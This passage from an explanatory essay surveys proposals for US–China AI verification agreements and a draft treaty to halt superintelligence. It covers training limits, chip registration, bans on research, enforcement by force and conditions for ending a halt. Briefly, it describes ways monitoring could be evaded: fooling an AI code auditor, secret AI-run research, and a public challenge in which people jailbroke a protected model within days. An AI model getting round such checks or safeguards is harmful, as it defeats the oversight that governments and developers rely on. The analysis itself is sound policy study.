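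With the gateway, the secretariat receives only hashes, which reveal almost nothing about the contents, and the company sees every bit that leaves. The secured cluster also reveals little if its verdict is a plain yes or no, since twenty such verdicts can carry at most twenty bits of information. But the timing of the hashes still shows when the data centre was busy. One recent study measured and reduced such leaks in six narrowly defined tasks. Daley calls it conjecture that anyone could do the same for a whole monitoring system that a hostile state is trying to exploit. No filter would affect what a country learns from its own satellites and spies.

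Daley also wants experts to test these doubts. A panel that both sides trust would agree on the kinds of cheating to consider, try them out and publish how likely the system was to catch each one. A politician who later claimed that some trick made the agreement worthless would have to dispute a measured detection rate. This might stop the standard for verification from rising each time a deal came close, though it would not settle how much risk is acceptable. Daley thinks this work would have to move much faster than the seismologists' work did before the nuclear test ban, in short cycles that could begin with each country running its own exercises.

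Little money has been available for such work. Baker and colleagues list $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of tamper-resistant monitoring devices, and between $2 million and $10 million expected in 2025 for hardware mechanisms more broadly. They estimate that one large replacement of insecure chips would cost about ten thousand times as much.

### What each side would have to gain

Let w be what a government expects to save if it learns of a rival's large run in time, for example by avoiding a rushed and expensive response. Let q be the chance that the checks really give that warning. Let h be what the government could gain by hiding its own large runs, and l the damage from secrets that leak through the checks. It has reason to join when

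qw > h + l

and an agreement is possible only if this holds for both countries. The feedback loop is in these terms too. Restricting access reduces l but also reduces q, while more intrusive checks raise both. Filterability matters because it might lower l without lowering q.

Daley expects the condition to hold when both countries plan to keep developing AI, neither thinks a small lead will turn into a lasting monopoly, and emergency responses to a surprise would hurt them more than secrecy helps them. The United States would then learn what China was doing with its computing power, which satellite images can't show. China would learn when an American company was training something much larger than its public models. Both would have less reason to assume the worst about a new data centre.

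The United States and China are unlikely to gain equally from declarations. Nvidia produces far more computing power than Huawei, so American companies would probably file most of them. American officials might feel that they were giving more warning than they received, while Chinese officials might worry about revealing how few large runs their country could carry out. A country that feared sabotage would also hesitate to announce which building held its most important project and for how many weeks.

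A leading country that expected its advantage to become permanent would refuse the agreement. Its h would be very large, because early warning would give its rival time to catch up or interfere. Engineers can raise q and lower l, but they can't do much about h, which depends on what each government believes superintelligence would let it do.

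## A draft treaty to halt superintelligence

The agreement that Daley describes would let the United States and China train models of any size as long as they declared each large run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would forbid large runs altogether. This draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is the most detailed treaty text yet on the subject. It would stop the development of more capable general-purpose AI until people know how to build superintelligence safely, which might take decades.

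Scher and colleagues mainly argue that nobody can predict how much training will make an AI dangerous. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier version of the proposal, Scher (2025) compared AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog. Scher and colleagues add that even a 10% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task, while most gave a lower chance.

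They want a worldwide halt because a narrower one would delay superintelligence only briefly. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

### The fifteen articles

Scher and colleagues say that they are not experts in international law and that their numbers are guesses. They try to find a precedent for almost everything they propose.

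| Article | What it would do | Main precedents cited |
|---|---|---|
| I. Purpose | Forbid members to develop superintelligence or allow it on their territory | Non-Proliferation Treaty; 1995 ban on blinding lasers |
| II. Definitions | Define AI, chips and units of computing | Terms from earlier arms treaties; a US Senate bill on AI whistleblowers |
| III. Governing bodies | Set up a council of the United States and China, with a technical body under it | The IAEA's board; the INF and START treaties, whose members did their own checking |
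| IV. Training | Limit the operations used in training | 1974 treaty capping underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons; Washington Naval Treaty; START I |
| V. Existing chips | Make members register clusters and keep them at declared sites | Ship lists in the Washington Naval Treaty; START I's exchange of missile locations |
| VI. New chips | Track chips from the factory and restrict exports to non-members | INF factory monitoring; Western export controls during the Cold War |
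| VII. Use of chips | Require continuous checks at declared sites | IAEA cameras and seals; START I's sharing of missile test data |
| VIII. Research | Restrict research that leads towards superintelligence | US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made nuclear weapons data secret by default |
| IX. Checks on research | Allow interviews, auditors and the tracking of researchers | A centre founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work; IAEA interviews |
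| X. Intelligence and inspections | Protect satellites and whistleblowers, and allow short-notice inspections | ABM Treaty; Chemical Weapons Convention |
| XI. Disputes | Require an accused member to explain itself within five days | Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten |
| XII. Protective actions | Permit sabotage or attack against forbidden projects | UN Charter; sanctions, sabotage and air strikes against Iran; the 1998 bombing of Iraq |
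| XIII. Reviews | Test new models to see whether the limits are still low enough | START I's test data; the IAEA's public reports |
| XIV. Revision | Let the council amend the treaty, with a review every three years | Review conferences on nuclear and biological weapons |
| XV. Withdrawal | Require a year's notice and the surrender of chips | Chemical Weapons Convention; Outer Space Treaty; UN sanctions on North Korea |

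Scher cites these precedents only to show that governments have done similar things before, not that a halt would be routine. The precedents are much stronger for counting and inspecting equipment than for restricting research. Those for Article VIII are mostly American secrecy and export laws, and none is an international ban on a field of civilian research.

### Two governments with a veto

The United States and China would be the first members of the Executive Council and could admit others. The council would decide by consensus, and either country could veto the technical body's proposals. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could tighten the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

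*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version for the general public from If Anyone Builds It, sets the same limits on training but would be governed differently. It would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a fifteen-seat council, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected countries. The council would make most decisions by majority vote.

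Scher and colleagues model their short-notice inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which only a large majority can stop an inspection. Their draft, however, requires the consent of both the United States and China before an inspection can begin. This difference would matter most when either country suspected the other of cheating, because China could block the inspection of a suspicious building in China, and the United States could do the same at home. Either could also block a finding that it had broken the treaty.

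A veto like the one Baruch ruled out in 1946 would make this treaty easier for both governments to sign, but each would be less reassured by the other's signature. Majority voting avoids that problem, though neither government is likely to let other countries outvote it on whether to search a military site.

Scher and colleagues partly make up for the veto by having each of the two countries run its own verification effort. The technical body would give both countries everything it learned, which is almost the opposite of the filtering Daley recommends. Each government would get more evidence about its rival but also reveal more of its own secrets.

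### The limits on training

The draft has three limits, each measured in total operations:

- No developer may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations.
- No developer may spend more than 10²³ operations on further training of an existing model.
- A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, after a review of the code and data.

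Smaller runs need no permission. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

The upper limit is a hundredth of the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 order. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the best of its time, took about three times as many operations to train as the draft would allow. Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level of existing models because developers keep learning to do more with the same computing power. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit. Anyone can download many of these, so the treaty would let people keep using them but restrict further training.

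Article II defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could hardly test for that, so the draft presumes that any unauthorised run above the limits is an attempt to build it. Unlike under the ban on biological weapons, they would not have to prove what the developer intended.

### Registering the chips

Members would have 120 days to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and to house it at a declared site. At 50% utilisation and low numerical precision, 16 of these chips would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. The owner of an unregistered cluster could therefore train a small model unnoticed, but a forbidden one would take years to train.

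The deadline looks unrealistic for the smallest clusters. In Scher and colleagues' own timetable, authorities monitor clusters above 10,000 chips from the first day, above 1,000 by day 10 and above 100 by day 100, but they expect registering clusters near the 16-chip limit to take until the second year. Scher and colleagues also estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and sales records are unlikely to show where all the chips ended up.

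Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely, and most large data centres could stay where they are. But if the available checks could not show that a chip was doing permitted work, its operator would have to switch it off. Most methods of monitoring chips from outside are still unfinished, so at first operators would often have to choose between accepting permanent foreign inspectors and shutting down the data centre. Military and intelligence sites could have more automated checks and fewer visits. Scher and colleagues admit that other members might find this unfair. Such sites would also be a natural place to hide a forbidden project.

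Putting chips in a few known places also makes them easier to bomb. Scher and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a state planning a breakout would know that others could stop it. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the same exposure gives states a reason to refuse inspectors.

New chips would be easier to track. Scher and colleagues think only two or three plants can support the process used to make most AI chips. The industry's reliance on Taiwan's TSMC creates a diplomatic problem, because China does not recognise Taiwan as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying an arrangement under which Taiwan admits nuclear inspectors through an agreement with the United States and the IAEA. Non-members could not normally buy AI chips, so countries that wanted them would have a reason to join. The council could also cap annual production to stop members from stockpiling chips for a breakout.

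### Why the draft restricts research

A limit on operations would gradually become less effective if research continued. According to a study that Scher and colleagues cite, the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold a year. At that rate, in four years the owner of 16 chips could train a model in nine days that would match one trained with 10²⁴ operations today. Some advances come all at once, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven.

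Article VIII therefore restricts five kinds of research:

- better training methods for general-purpose AI;
- ways to train across scattered computers or to evade the limits;
- approaches to AI other than machine learning;
- better ways to manufacture AI chips;
- faster or more efficient chip designs.

The technical body would sort this work into "controlled" research, which could continue under supervision, and "banned" research, which members could not fund, teach or publish. Scientists could still use AI to discover drugs or study the climate.

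Inspectors can measure a training run without judging its purpose, but they have no such measure for a research idea. A method that helps a hospital train a model on fewer scans might also help a company train a better chatbot. The draft by Scher and colleagues covers only methods that would "significantly" advance AI towards superintelligence or sharply reduce the computing it needs. *If Anyone Builds It* would restrict any improvement to leading methods that makes models more capable or efficient. Scher's wording exempts more harmless research but leaves more room for argument about what it covers.

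### Checking a ban on research

In the 2025 talk, Scher called verification of the research ban one of the plan's weak points. Ten months later, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) listed 28 measures that might help, many of them untested for this purpose.

Research is hard to police because it needs so little equipment. Scher cites an estimate that developers needed the computing power of fewer than eight H100s for about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Eight H100s is half the size of the smallest cluster that members would have to register. But many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret group would eventually want more chips.

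**Declared organisations** would be the easiest to monitor. Companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek would have to stop research on more capable models but could keep offering their existing ones. Inspectors could work there permanently, as they do at American nuclear power plants. An AI program could read all the company's code and report only possible violations, which would protect trade secrets. The inspectors would need to be sure that the program had received all the code and that nobody had tricked it. Companies could have employees from several departments sign statements that no banned work was under way, but a company that organised its cheating well would still get the signatures. None of these measures would reveal a government project in an undeclared building.

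**Interviews** are practical because few people can advance the most capable AI; Scher estimates thousands or tens of thousands. Inspectors could ask former AI researchers what they have been doing since the ban and check the answers against their employment and travel. The researcher's own government might send an observer to prevent mistreatment, but a researcher would be unlikely to confess in front of that observer. Lie detectors are too unreliable to establish whether someone is lying, though Scher thinks a suspicious result could prompt a closer look.

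**Whistleblowers** could expose projects that inspectors would miss. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. The draft treaty promises asylum to informants and their families. Scher considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the most effective ways to detect secret projects. But a government can make whistleblowing less likely by choosing a small and loyal team.

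**Monitoring of chip use** might catch a secret group at a later stage. Suppose researchers test a new training method on a few hidden chips and then need a large registered cluster to train the full model. Inspectors at that cluster would compare the training code with a list of approved techniques. An unknown method would reveal forbidden research, even if inspectors had never found the original laboratory. The check fails if the group also has a secret data centre large enough for the final run, and Scher calls secret data centres the hardest problem.

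Automated research would make the task much harder. The 2025 draft concentrates on training because, as of August that year, existing models did not seem able to advance AI much by themselves. By June 2026, Scher expected that AI systems would be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, when any agreement took effect. A secret project would then need chips and a copy of a capable model, but hardly any scientists who might reveal it. Inspectors would have to monitor what AI systems were working on at almost every cluster, including small ones. One of Scher's suggestions is to limit code to 5% of a new model's training data so that the model would be bad at AI research, but this would not affect capable models that already exist.

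The ban might slow progress a good deal even if it didn't catch everyone, since most researchers and investors obey the law. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, a threefold gain in efficiency would take between ten and a hundred years instead of one. That would be a great success unless a single government was behind much of the remaining effort.

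### Enforcement by force

Article XII lets any member act against a project if it has credible evidence that the project is aimed at superintelligence, even in a country that never joined. Except in emergencies, the member must first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. After that it may sabotage the project, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. It must publicly explain what it is attacking and when it will stop, and it may not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. Other members promise not to retaliate.

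Unlike the sabotage that Hendrycks and his co-authors propose, these attacks would enforce a written rule that members had accepted. Scher and colleagues argue that states would consider force anyway, so it is better to say openly when they may use it. They also believe the treaty could not deter reckless projects without this last resort.

The council would review an attack only after it had happened, and the United States or China could veto criticism of its own attacks. A member could therefore destroy a harmless data centre on bad intelligence and face no penalty under the treaty. Scher and colleagues cite the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998 as a precedent, but Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, and its obstruction of inspectors made it look as if they were continuing.

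Using force would be most dangerous between the two leading members. If China concluded that an American data centre was breaking the treaty, it would have to consider attacking a nuclear power. The promise not to retaliate would offer little protection, because a government that had secretly broken the treaty's main rule would be unlikely to keep that promise.

### A right to leave, without the chips

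The treaty has no end date, but a member may withdraw if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, a condition also found in nuclear treaties. A withdrawing member must give twelve months' notice and, during that year, hand over or disable its registered clusters and chip-making equipment. After leaving, it can still be attacked under Article XII.

Scher and colleagues want leaving to be difficult because one country's departure could start a race among the rest. But a government that leaves to build superintelligence has a strong reason to keep its chips, and the treaty provides no way to stop it except force. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards but left them out of the draft treaty. Examples include off-switches that each side controls in the other's data centres, and chips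 that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. Most of these safeguards would need new hardware.

Finke proposes four months' notice so that members could leave quickly enough to stay ahead if a country outside the treaty began to catch up. The draft's twelve months instead protect the countries that remain, which would need time to confirm that the departing state could no longer build dangerous AI. Finke would not include a right to withdraw if every country able to develop leading AI had joined.

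### When should a halt end?

The treaty does not say what would end the halt. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions, including years of success in aligning AI (making it reliably pursue the goals people intend), broad scientific agreement that the methods would work for superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. They would also want a single, internationally monitored development project. Either the United States or China could keep the halt in place by refusing to amend the treaty.

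Governments would find it hard to agree on when the halt should end because they might join for different reasons. One might fear extinction, another mass unemployment or a rival's military lead. Finke therefore compares possible conditions for ending it by how accurately they track the danger, how easily everyone can verify them, how much freedom they leave to governments and whether they have worked before. Conditions that track the danger accurately are often hard to verify.

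A fixed date is the easiest condition to verify, but AI may be no safer when that date arrives. A panel of experts could judge the danger more accurately, but governments might reject its verdict. Technical tests can also mislead. In one experiment that Finke describes, paid testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days.

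A long period without accidents would be weak evidence too, because it would cover only existing models, not the stronger ones that would follow. Someone who wanted the halt to continue could even deliberately cause an accident.

Finke recommends a first term of five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. If members could not agree on those conditions by the end of the term, they could extend the halt for two years or let it end. None of the treaties Finke studied specifies what achievement would end it, so governments would have little to copy.

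A known end date could restart the race. Finke warns that developers who expected the halt to expire could use the last months to prepare for a surge. They could collect data, hire staff and reserve chips without breaking any limit on training. At the speed the draft assumes, a developer with 100,000 H100s could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations about 12 days after the limits lapsed. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state complies because it fears losing future cooperation, so cheating would also become more tempting as the end date approached and less cooperation remained.

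The Washington Naval Treaty ended this way. Japan gave notice in 1934, the limits expired at the end of 1936, and the major navies went back to building larger battleships. Finke would rather raise the limit on AI training in small steps as members met each condition. No one could then gain much from being first on a particular day, provided the checks continued at each new level.

### Objections to a halt

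Many critics would object that the treaty gives too much power to governments, which would register computers, monitor scientists and decide which ideas people could publish. Scher and colleagues concede that a government could use such measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. They reply that the alternative is worse, because a private company would probably build superintelligence with little public oversight, and between one and ten people might control it. This is a reasonable answer to people who expect superintelligence soon. It is less convincing for other countries, which would accept limits that the United States and China could amend without their consent, and would have to give up their chips if they left in protest.

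The lost benefits could also be enormous. Scher and colleagues would let people keep today's models and develop specialised ones, but they accept that the world would go without many useful inventions. Scher contrasts AI with the ozone-depleting chemicals that governments restricted in 1987. The market for those chemicals was worth around $10 billion, whereas Nvidia alone was worth about $4 trillion in August 2025. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the first measures sales and the second a company's value, but the industry that would oppose a halt is clearly far larger.

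Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year pause might reduce the danger substantially, but they would not rely on it. Some researchers hope that a short pause would be enough, because AI itself could soon work out how to make more powerful AI safe. Scher and colleagues respond that early systems may not be capable enough to do this, and that more capable ones may not be trustworthy.

The fear of cheating is harder to answer. Scher writes that the United States and China might each secretly set aside some chips and a few top scientists before inspectors arrived, and admits that such projects would be difficult to rule out. Inspections, intelligence and informants would make them riskier. Scher adds that a state would gain nothing from a superintelligence that also killed its own people.

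That last argument changes the incentives in Coe and Vaynman's model. A government that believes winning the race would be fatal has no reason to cheat, however poor the inspections are. But if it believes it could control a superintelligence, the prize is so large that almost no level of inspection would deter it from cheating. The treaty would therefore depend heavily on what leaders on both sides believed about the danger, and on whether each side could tell what the other believed.

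Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty does not exist. They want a text ready in case leaders change their minds quickly, as seismologists had a monitoring system ready when governments finally negotiated a complete nuclear test ban. In autumn 2026, the White House was still rejecting both a pause and international rules.

### Could governments skip the earlier steps?

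Scher and colleagues expect the treaty to come fourth in a sequence of six stages.

| Stage | What the draft assumes | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and China renounce some uses of AI, including first use of AI cyberattacks on vital services, and begin to track chips | A joint statement on human control of nuclear weapons, but no cyber pledge |
| 2 | They open secure channels, exchange confidential reports on powerful systems and announce large training runs | An incident channel agreed on paper, but no announcements of training runs |
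| 3 | They negotiate limits and test ways to check them | Research by private groups, but no official talks on limits |
| 4 | The treaty takes effect | A private draft |
| 5 | Members work on making superintelligence safe | Not begun as a joint effort |
| 6 | Members build superintelligence with safeguards | Not begun |

*If Anyone Builds It* doesn't recommend smaller steps first, because it argues that the situation is already out of hand and may not become clearer in time. A sufficiently frightening accident might persuade governments to go straight to a halt, and they could do so without a joint declaration or a working hotline. If monitoring technology weren't finished, they could switch off the largest clusters and post inspectors in the buildings.

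The draft treaty's timetable for registering chips assumes that each government is already tracking its own clusters above 1,000 chips when the treaty takes effect, and that intelligence agencies have a good idea of what their rivals own. Otherwise, inspectors would have no earlier record to compare with the first declarations, so nobody could tell whether they were complete. Each side would then have good reason to suspect the other of hiding chips.

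Moving slowly is also risky. If governments knew a year in advance that inspectors would check their chips, Scher warns, one of them might use the year to build a secret data centre. Chips would also keep spreading, and AI would take over more of the research that inspectors are supposed to watch. Quietly tracking chips now would reduce both risks, because it needs no treaty and would make chips harder to hide later.
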